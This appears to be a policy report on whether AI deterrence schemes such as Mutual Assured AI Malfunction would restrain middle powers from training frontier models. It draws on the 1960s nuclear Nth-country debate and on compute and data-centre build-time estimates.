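# The Nth-country problem in AI: whether great-power deterrence reaches middle powers

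## Background: middle powers, frontier AI and deterrence

The Nth-country problem is the question of what happens when a strategic technology held by a few states spreads to others, one after another. Strategists in the 1960s asked it about nuclear weapons, with N standing for the next country to acquire them. The same question now applies to the most capable artificial intelligence, which almost no one builds except companies in the United States and China. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether threats of sabotage could keep those two countries from racing recklessly. The debate has mostly been about those two countries, and it is much less clear whether such threats would also restrain France, India, Israel, South Korea or the Gulf monarchies if one of them decided to build such AI.

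In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that the episode showed much of the world how far its access to the best AI depends on one government.

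### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is about as capable as the best models in existence at the time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Training a frontier model takes compute, meaning specialised chips plus the data centres and power that run them.

Compute is also a rough measure of whether a model is at the frontier. Engineers can estimate how many arithmetic operations went into training a model, and legislators have written such numbers into law. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25. These thresholds are fixed while the frontier advances, so a country could train a model above California's threshold in 2028 and still be far behind the leaders.

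### Who counts as a middle power

The older way to define a middle power is by general national power. GCSP's *The Agency of Middle Powers in a Fragmented and Polarised World* (2026), a brief from a security-policy centre in Geneva, gives the usual definition, that a middle power has greater material capacities than a small power but lesser ones than a great power. In *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report*, Patton and Sato (2025) measure national power by scoring 27 Asian and Pacific countries and territories, including the United States, on 131 indicators. They divide the scale into categories at 70, 40 and 10 points. They class the United States (80.4) and China (73.7) as superpowers and India (40.0) now as a "major power". The middle powers range from Japan (38.8) to Brunei (10.6) and include Russia and North Korea.

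This is not much use by itself as a guide to which countries matter in AI. Brunei is not about to train a frontier model, and a country's military and diplomatic strength is a poor indicator of its chip resources. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) instead classifies countries by their position in the AI economy. It defines a middle power as one that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how other countries' models are used, through its market, regional influence or rules. A country hosts a frontier developer if any developer headquartered there had trained a model using at least 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but below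 this threshold. The paper also lists Britain, presumably because Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, has an American parent company.

Schwab and colleagues built this definition to study regulation. They included Kenya and Nigeria because both are drafting demanding rules, and they also considered regional spread and their own languages when choosing the sample. The twenty countries are therefore not a list of candidates to build frontier AI.

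"Middle power" also has a diplomatic meaning. In *Middle Powers*, the framework for a Harvard project, O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf reserve it for countries that have placed themselves between the United States and China without committing entirely to either. Their first thirteen case studies leave out France, Japan, South Korea and Israel, which are some of the countries most likely to build frontier AI. Singapore is the only state that counts as a middle power on all three lists.

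| State | By general power (Asia and Pacific only) | By lack of a frontier developer | By standing between the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Major power | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Not among the thirteen |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Not among the thirteen |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Not ranked | Yes | Not among the thirteen |
| Israel | Not ranked | Yes | Not among the thirteen |
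| United Arab Emirates | Not ranked | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Not ranked | Not in the sample | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Not in the sample | Not among the thirteen |

Because this report asks who might build frontier AI next, it defines a middle power as a state other than the United States and China that has enough wealth, industry or influence to affect how AI is built or used, but currently has no frontier developer. An entrant is a middle power that is building the means to train frontier models or has decided to. Under this definition, Russia is a middle power despite having one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. This fairly describes its position in AI, but a state that is weak in AI may still be strong in other ways.

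### Threats, and the promise that goes with them

Deterrence means persuading a state not to act by changing what it expects to happen if it does. In deterrence by punishment, the threatening state says it will penalize the target afterwards, for example by closing its markets to a country that builds frontier AI. In deterrence by denial, it makes the act unlikely to succeed. In either case, the target has to believe the threat. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, distinguishes between a target that thinks the threatening state is bluffing and one that thinks it lacks the means to follow through.

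Deterrence needs a believable assurance as well as a believable threat. The assurance is a promise that a state will not be attacked or cut off if it complies. A state that expects to be punished anyway gains nothing by complying, and may leave itself more exposed. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that every attempt at coercion, including deterrence, requires both. They also argue that a target's belief in an assurance depends on how powerful the coercing state is and whether it has a reputation for restraint.

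When a state makes its threat more believable, it tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, calls this the assurance dilemma and uses it to explain why strong states are so poor at coercing weak ones. Different counts put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent. These counts probably understate deterrence, since a deterrent threat that works may leave nothing to record. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors. He had concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, so he saw no reason to comply.

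Pauly lists several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does, and two of them closely fit a middle power. First, a middle power may face several demands at once, so giving way on one leaves it under pressure over the rest. South Africa's government in the 1980s expected no relief from giving up its nuclear programme, because the sanctions were also about apartheid. Second, a middle power may face several coercers, and a bargain with one does not bind the others, so Beijing could still punish an entrant that had satisfied Washington.

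Many middle powers are American allies. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes coercive assurance ("if you comply, I will not harm you") from the reassurance given to an ally ("I will defend you"). To deter a South Korean AI project, Washington would have to offer coercive assurance to a government that already relies on the United States for defence.

Deterrence succeeds when the target holds back and nobody attacks. A preventive attack may use the same weapons as a deterrent threat, but it destroys a capability before it matures, regardless of what the target chooses. It is the remaining option when deterrence has failed or nobody has tried it.

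### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, applied deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named their proposed regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

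1. AI systems that carried out AI research without people could improve their successors so quickly that a modest lead became an enormous one. The end point would be superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. A state that alone controlled such a system could overpower its rivals. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger them as well. The rivals' survival is at stake either way.
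3. They will therefore not wait. They will try to disable the project before it nears completion.
4. They have the means, because frontier training depends on very large data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security.
5. A government that understands this expects its own bid for dominance to fail, and so has a reason not to make one.

The paper arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. The ladder is meant to let a rival signal alarm early, at a low rung, and leave time to negotiate.

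Steps 1 to 4 alone describe preventive attack. Only step 5 makes the scheme a form of deterrence, mainly deterrence by denial, because the racing state stands to lose the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept something close to this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

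In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the prediction into three claims. The first is that China will expect to be almost wholly disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which he thinks is about 70 percent likely. The second is that China will then attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months (60 percent, if the first claim holds). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent, if the first two hold). These estimates are one analyst's judgement, and together they make the whole prediction only about 25 percent likely, even though each step is more likely than not. Critics also argue, among other things, that Washington and Beijing cannot observe each other's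 projects well enough for deterrence to work, which is the theme of *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers.

### Where the argument leaves everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues try to influence the intentions of superpowers and limit the capability of "rogue actors" such as terrorists. A superpower will have the capability whatever anyone does, so they aim to dissuade it from using that capability to bid for dominance. They would keep advanced chips and dangerous models out of the hands of rogue actors. Denying a terrorist group the means is safer than relying on threats, because the group may have little that a threat could put at risk.

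Threats can reach a solvent, governed middle power because it has cities, export markets and a government that answers for what it does. It also buys chips, in some cases supplies the machines and parts used to make them, and is often an ally. Treating it like a smuggling ring would make no sense and would put those ties at risk. Yet it has no collection of AI projects comparable to the American or Chinese ones, so deterrence between it and a great power is not obviously mutual.

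The paper does not exclude such states. It warns in one sentence that a state can expect to see its AI project disabled if "any rival" believes the risk unacceptable, and does not limit the rival or the project to a superpower. A figure late in the paper mentions a "multipolar regime with responsible states", and the text briefly mentions allies, Singapore and the West's hold on the chip supply. Later writing has extended the logic. Delaney says that it applies to any pair of rival countries, and suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state let AI systems design their successors with minimal oversight, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned", because a loss of control would threaten them too.

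So the principle extends to an Nth country. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not work out how it would apply, including who would threaten France, whether an ally counts as a rival, and what promise an entrant would get in return for stopping short. It is also not obvious that the argument would apply to an entrant, because Steps 1 and 2 concern a state that is pulling away from everyone else, and an entrant starts from behind.

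### Competing for the lead, or crossing a danger line

An entrant could matter to the great powers in two quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A middle power might compete for the lead in AI, where only its position relative to its rivals matters. Delaney argues that no particular level of AI gives the United States supremacy, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its systems stay nearly as good as American ones. By the same reasoning, an entrant two years behind poses no threat of dominance, however impressive its model would have looked two years earlier. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) expects middle powers to stay behind, at least in cyber capability, where it thinks the next big advance is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

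The entrant might instead reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, well behind the leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues identify three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. For the first two, whether the entrant is second or tenth to reach them matters little to a potential victim. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a few dozen organisations in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A French or Emirati model that reached that level in 2028 would not change who leads, but it would still give its owner a formidable means of attack.

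Autonomous AI research is the difficult case because a laggard could reach it late and then use it to catch up. The leaders would presumably have reached it earlier and have more compute to exploit it, so a sudden overtaking is unlikely. However, a late entrant could still lose control of what it builds.

Even a fixed threshold shifts somewhat because defenders improve. Older models will find fewer flaws in software that better models have already searched and repaired, so the 2026 level of attack should be less effective in 2028. How much less depends on how fast the repairs spread, and Chatham House thinks cyber defence will need years to catch up. Until it does, an entrant that is far behind in the race can still be dangerous to its neighbours.

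## The Nth-country problem in the 1960s and what became of it

The worry about weak latecomers is older than AI. By the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and American analysts were writing about a "fourth country" problem. The first of many US intelligence estimates on it dates from June 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records. France became the fourth country when it tested a bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, and analysts then called the problem the "Nth country" problem.

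Two studies from those weeks used the new phrase. The National Planning Association, an American policy group, published *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control* in January. Fred Iklé and five colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, finished *The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons to Additional Countries* two days after the French test. The National Security Archive (2025) cites both as examples of a common fear among experts that new nuclear states would make the world less stable and reduce US influence over it.

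The National Planning Association's study grouped countries by their physical ability to make nuclear weapons. Healey (1960), then a Labour MP and later defence secretary, summarised the lists for British readers in *The Race Against the H-Bomb*. The study found that, besides France, eleven countries could make nuclear weapons within five years from their own resources, among them Canada, China, India, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Eight more could do it with extra scientists, and another six would probably need industrial help as well. The study estimated that the first two bombs would cost $150 million, or as little as $10 million for a country whose civilian reactors had already produced the plutonium.

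Most of these countries were not enemies of the United States. In *The Role of Smaller Powers*, Doty (1960) sorted the first twenty, including France, by alliance. Seven belonged to NATO, four belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and several others were European neutrals.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, took up the problem of allies acquiring the bomb in "Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country", published in April 1961. The title refers to how governments that had just acquired the bomb, or were about to, saw the danger as starting with the next country after themselves. According to Sokolski's *Timely Warnings Still*, Wohlstetter thought this a serious mistake because the new nuclear state itself already weakened the alliance. *Rethinking N+1*, in The National Interest, describes his remedy as an American nuclear guarantee for Europe and joint planning within NATO, supported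 by export controls and modest arms control.

*A Strategy of Diffusion*, an essay from about 1963, objected that the algebraic label "Nth country" showed how little strategists thought about which countries would get the bomb.

### What strategists feared

The fullest official account of the dangers is the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, an estimate that the US intelligence agencies agreed on in June 1963.

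More arsenals mean more chances of an accidental explosion. The analysts also expected the risk to rise because elaborate safety measures are expensive and "temptingly easy to dispense with". They thought an accident would probably frighten other governments away from building weapons, and saw only a slight chance that a stray missile landing on a major power would start a nuclear exchange.

**Loss of central control.** A disobedient or confused unit might fire a weapon without orders from the national leadership. Poor safeguards make this more likely, but even a perfectly reliable bomb would not prevent it. An alliance's leading power could also lose control over its allies. The CIA analysts called the French and Chinese programmes a direct challenge to Washington and Moscow, and expected relations within both blocs to become less predictable.

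Healey described a "political chain reaction" in which each new nuclear state alarms its enemies and makes its friends jealous. He thought Britain had set a precedent for France, and that West Germany, Italy and Belgium might follow within five years. Moscow would then be unable to refuse China, and once China had the bomb, Japan, India and perhaps Indonesia would have to get it too. His evidence was that no country physically able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so, a generalisation from four countries.

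**Small states drawing in large ones.** The United States and the Soviet Union already tended to get involved in local crises, and the analysts thought they might do so more often if one of the local sides had nuclear weapons. They still considered escalation to general war unlikely, since both superpowers would want the fighting to stop. Healey reported that some Europeans thought a small European force was worth having because its use would bring in the American bombers. This is the idea behind what strategists call catalytic war.

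### The Livermore experiment

The assumption behind all these fears was that an ordinary country could design a bomb. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, set out to test this. It wanted to find out what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do with only unclassified information (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

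The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations. They could use published literature and unclassified help with computing and other technical work. They had security clearances because American law made any weapon design secret as soon as they produced it.

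The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing. A raised eyebrow at the wrong moment could have told them which ideas were promising.

The imaginary country could afford only one kind of bomb material, and the physicists chose plutonium for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. A gun-type uranium bomb, like the one that destroyed Hiroshima, would have been quicker to design, but the implosion bomb offered more room for later development. The physicists admitted that they also found it a more interesting problem. Two critics of the experiment replied that a real government might have preferred quick results.

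They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 they submitted it to a hypothetical test. After their final briefing at Livermore, they learned that the bomb would probably have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck, and a machine shop could have made it from their report.

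This is good evidence that secrecy about design was a weak barrier. The physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not, and they could draw on twenty years of published research. But James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. The three also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test, and they built nothing, so the experiment did not test the practical skills that engineers and technicians learn from each other on the job.

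It also took for granted the hardest part, obtaining the plutonium. The report's appendix listed plutonium as the main expense. Producing fifty kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, at a typical cost of about $60 million, plus $10 million and several hundred staff each year. The National Security Archive still regards access to such material as the most important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

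### Forecasts and outcomes

President Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. Carl Robichaud (*Asterisk*, 2023) traces Kennedy's pessimism to a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara had named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973, and thought many more could follow as it became cheaper.

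The actual number of nuclear-armed countries was six in 1970, counting Israel, which had secretly built a bomb in 1967. It was seven in 1975, after India's 1974 test. Today it is nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

| Forecast | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, January 1960 | 11 countries besides France able within five years, 14 more with help | Three of the 25 ever built weapons (China, India, South Africa) |
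| McNamara, February 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might have weapons by 1973 | China and Israel did; India and South Africa followed later |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps ten nuclear powers by 1970, fifteen or twenty by 1975 | Six, then seven |
| CIA, June 1963 | Eight countries able within ten years, but no widespread spread | China and Israel within ten years, India a year later |

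The National Planning Association's list assessed countries' capabilities, so it is unfair to treat it as a prediction, though people did at the time. In a 1976 essay reprinted with Sokolski's commentary, Wohlstetter recalled how the novelist C. P. Snow had turned it into a claim that a dozen or more states needed perhaps six years to acquire the bomb. The list was a poor guide to which countries would build nuclear weapons. Of the six that have done so since France, three (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are not on it.

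Such pessimism was normal. *Predicting Proliferation*, Moeed Yusuf's review of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, found in a passage Robichaud quotes that the "overwhelming majority" of classified and academic studies concluded that further spread was inevitable. Forecasters also reacted strongly to the latest event. The CIA had expected at most one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, yet a year after India's test it listed ten candidates.

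The estimate of June 1963 is an exception. It judged that political will would matter more than wealth or technical skill, so it considered which governments wanted the bomb as well as which could build it. It predicted that China would probably test in late 1964 or later, and China tested in October 1964. It also predicted that Israel would try to build a bomb, and that India would reach the point of being able to build one and then wait. It estimated that Canada would need only one to two years after deciding to build a bomb, less than any other candidate except China, which had already begun, but Canada never decided to build one.

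No rapid cascade followed either. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, calculates that a new nuclear power has appeared about once every seven years. Healey was partly right about China's neighbours. India tested a nuclear device ten years after China, but Japan and Indonesia have not tested one.

### Why the number stayed low

Scholars disagree about why fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than Kennedy had feared, and their explanations overlap. The number was already below his figure by 1970, so it helps to ask which causes were present in the 1960s.

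This makes it hard to give the Non-Proliferation Treaty the main credit for the early years. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to spread them, and the others promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the nuclear states agreed to help with civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out at first, so the treaty did not bind many of the countries that mattered most.

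The treaty became more useful as governments added to it. After India's test, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only under inspection. The treaty had 91 members by 1975 and now has 191. Robichaud thinks that the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any formal rule. The 1963 estimate predicted that China would refuse such a treaty and that France and Israel probably would not join. But it also predicted that the mere existence of a treaty would discourage other countries and strengthen opponents of the bomb inside each one.

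Alliances helped limit proliferation from the beginning. A country under American protection had less need for its own nuclear weapons, and Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection. The CIA analysts expected West Germany to stay non-nuclear unless it began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend it. Moscow suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. But alliances cannot explain why Sweden and Switzerland stayed non-nuclear, since they had the means to build weapons and no ally committed to defending them.

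The effect of superpower pressure is hard to separate from that of alliances, because the same government usually provided both. Miller argues that Washington generally kept worried allies non-nuclear by combining coercion with reassurance. Wohlstetter's 1976 essay describes how American opposition stopped France from selling reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, to South Korea and Taiwan. Military force played a smaller part. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, long after most capable countries had decided against a bomb.

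The 1963 estimate put the cost of a minimal programme, making one or two small bombs a year, at $140–180 million up to the first explosion, which many industrial countries could afford. A programme for 15 to 30 bombs a year would have cost $600–700 million, and modern missiles and warheads far more. France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, including civilian work. The analysts thought most European governments would find a serious force too expensive and see no point in a token one.

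The remaining explanation is lack of desire. Robichaud treats it as central, arguing that most states that considered the bomb decided it was not worth having. This is close to true by definition, since any state that could have built a bomb and did not must have preferred not to. The other explanations help account for that preference, because guarantees reduced the benefit of a bomb, and controls and threats made one harder and riskier to build. Still, Robichaud's point corrects Healey, who treated desire as constant and assumed that only capability varied. South Africa even dismantled six bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

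The alliance explanation now faces a test. *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026) describes South Koreans debating whether to build their own bomb because they fear the United States will abandon them. If American guarantees weaken and the number of nuclear-armed states stays at nine, the other explanations will look stronger.

### Would more nuclear states be so bad?

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, doubted that a slow spread was dangerous at all. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, starts from how states behave when no higher authority protects them:

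1. Each state has to provide for its own security.
2. War becomes less likely as its expected cost rises relative to the possible gain.
3. Against a nuclear state, the closer an attacker comes to a major victory, the more it invites nuclear retaliation. Only small gains are safe, and they are hardly worth a war.
4. High potential costs make governments careful. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy win, while Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious over Cuba in 1962.
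5. A state that can retaliate does not need extra territory as a buffer, so one common motive for conquest disappears.
6. A defender usually cares more about keeping its land than an attacker does about taking it, and the attacker knows this.
7. Relative strength is easier to judge than it used to be. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a better missile on one side does not make the other side's missiles useless.
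8. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, with seven possessors in the first 35 years, so other states have time to adjust.

Waltz concluded that more nuclear states might lead to fewer wars. He did not think they would upset the balance between the superpowers, since small nuclear forces under separate governments do not add up to a large one.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied to Waltz in a book they wrote together in 1995. His main objection was that Waltz's argument concerned states, while military organisations look after the weapons. Organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. Officers may favour attacking a rival before its bomb is ready, or neglect the dull, expensive work of making their own forces able to survive an attack. A state that cannot strike back cannot deter an attack, so premises 3 to 6 all depend on that work.

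Sagan also thought accidents were inevitable in systems as complicated as nuclear forces. In one of his examples, from the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

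Waltz answered that new nuclear states would have few weapons and could guard them more easily. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits his view. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and near misses like the one in Wisconsin suggest that luck played some part in avoiding nuclear war. With only nine nuclear states, it is hard to tell a safe system from a lucky one, so the record does not settle the argument.

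### What carries over to AI

Of the barriers to building nuclear weapons, scarce material has the clearest counterpart in AI. Published AI research does not give anyone a large data centre, just as published knowledge of bomb design did not give anyone plutonium. Robichaud makes this comparison, noting that outsiders can find and observe the big clusters of chips. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Compute is also a weaker barrier than plutonium, because improved training methods get more capability out of the same chips each year.

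Staying near the AI frontier is expensive, as staying in the missile race was. But a token nuclear arsenal was of little use to most European governments, while an AI model somewhat behind the best can still handle hospital paperwork and write software. A middle power therefore has a reason to build one even if it never expects to catch up.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest here. The bomb has almost no civilian use, so a government that gave it up lost little apart from a weapon and some prestige. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer reactors in exchange because a reactor is different from a bomb, even if the two share some technology. An AI model may be both the peaceful product and the source of danger, so an equivalent treaty would have to offer a substitute for the model itself.

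Access to an ally's models is the obvious substitute and would do for AI roughly what the American guarantee did for West Germany. But a government can lose access in an afternoon, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. AI also has no equivalent yet of Hiroshima, which showed leaders what they were being asked to renounce. And the superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from their allies, whereas American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI to their countries' allies.

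The seventh premise of Waltz's case for calm does not hold for AI. Frontier models are more like battleships than missiles, because a rival's better model can find weaknesses that an older one missed, and estimates of relative strength soon go out of date. His eighth premise is also doubtful, because AI can change a great deal in a few years.

The number of nuclear states falls only when one of them disarms, as South Africa did, but a country can drop out of the group at the AI frontier without giving up any dangerous capability, if it stops advancing while others continue. The number of states at the frontier could therefore stay at two while the number able to do serious harm kept rising.

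## Which middle powers could train a frontier model by 2030

No middle power is on course to train a frontier model on its own in 2030 if the frontier keeps advancing at the pace it has since 2020. By then, several could train a model about as good as the leading models of 2028. Each state's prospects depend mostly on how many chips it can install and power, and on whether anyone abroad can switch them off.

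### What a state has to control

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes national AI capability as layers that run from chips and energy to data, models and skilled people. Brookings (2026) considers owning every layer infeasible for almost all countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips.

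A looser test is more useful here. A state can train independently if no foreign government or company could stop a training run that the state had decided on. It then needs control of:

- enough advanced chips, installed at home, though a foreign company may have made them;
- the electricity to run them for months without a break;
- the money to buy the chips outright, since a landlord can end a lease;
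- researchers who know how to run training at this scale;
- training data;
- a lasting right to use all this, free of licences or contracts that an outsider can revoke.

Data is the easiest requirement to meet, because anyone can collect text from the public web, although copyright law makes that riskier in some countries. The hardest is a lasting right to use the chips, because nearly every middle power buys American chips subject to American conditions.

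Much of the compute that middle powers announce does not count towards their ability to train a frontier model, because someone else owns it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives the example of a Microsoft data centre in Kenya. Kenya does not automatically control the models that Microsoft trains there. A host country can still tax the operator, inspect the site and insist on local partners. In an emergency it could presumably seize the building, but it would lose the operator's engineers and probably its next delivery of chips.

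### How long a training run takes

The usual unit of compute is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations a second. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a cluster typically achieves around 40 percent of its maximum. For 100,000 such chips:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, therefore takes about 29 days. A run of 10^27 takes about 290 days, which is close to the practical limit. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later with newer ones.

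Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came into wide use in 2025, each do roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

| Size of run | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 3.7 million (Hyperion, 2028) |
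|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29 days | 2 days | Under a day |
| 10^27 | 290 days | 19 days | 8 days |
| 10^28 | 8 years | 6 months | 11 weeks |
| 10^29 | 79 years | 5 years | 2 years |

### What a frontier run needs, now and in 2030

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Leading developers now rarely publish such figures. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest runs of mid-2026 at around 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by early 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030.

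Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects training runs of about 10^29 operations that year, on clusters that cost more than $100 billion. Finishing such a run in nine months would take nearly 11 million H100-equivalents, though fewer actual chips, because chips will be faster by then. A single very large site might be enough, since *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites a range of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations for data centres of one to five gigawatts. (A gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges that growth at this pace is technically feasible until about 2030. If investors lost patience and growth slowed, an entrant would need less compute to reach the frontier.

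Published training costs vary widely because some count a single run and others count the whole cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a 100,000-chip cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. If a $4 billion cluster lasts four years, a four-month run uses up about a twelfth of its value, or roughly $330 million. Training a frontier model can therefore cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a country that wants independence has to pay billions for the whole cluster.

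A state also has to pay for much more than the final training run. Developers test many training methods on a small scale before they commit to a large run, and in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for these experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, for research and for serving customers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. A state with one 100,000-chip cluster could use it for an entire year on a single 10^27 FLOP run, which would leave no compute for the experiments needed to do the run well.

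### How quickly countries can build

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over twelve years to try to work out why data centres are built where they are. They used estimates of construction and equipment costs, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time from approval to first operation. With Blackwell chips, such a centre would hold the equivalent of a little over 100,000 H100s.

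They found that delay matters more than any other cost they varied. In the United States, each lost year takes about $550 million off a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, whereas doubling the price of electricity takes off $441 million. Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour help little. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski count this as a handicap, but on these figures Europe's slow grid connections are a bigger one.

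The table applies their build times to a project that begins in January 2027. It also uses their assumption that filling the building with chips takes another year after the first ones switch on.

| Country | Approval to first operation | First chips running | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | November 2028 | November 2029 |
| United States | 24 months | January 2029 | January 2030 |
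| Britain | 34 months | November 2029 | November 2030 |
| South Korea | 40 months | May 2030 | May 2031 |
| Germany | 42 months | July 2030 | July 2031 |

An average South Korean or German project that started from nothing in 2027 would therefore finish too late for a 290-day training run in 2030. These estimates are rough medians, and those for countries outside the United States rest on a few projects and a good deal of judgement. Governments can also build faster than these medians. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months.

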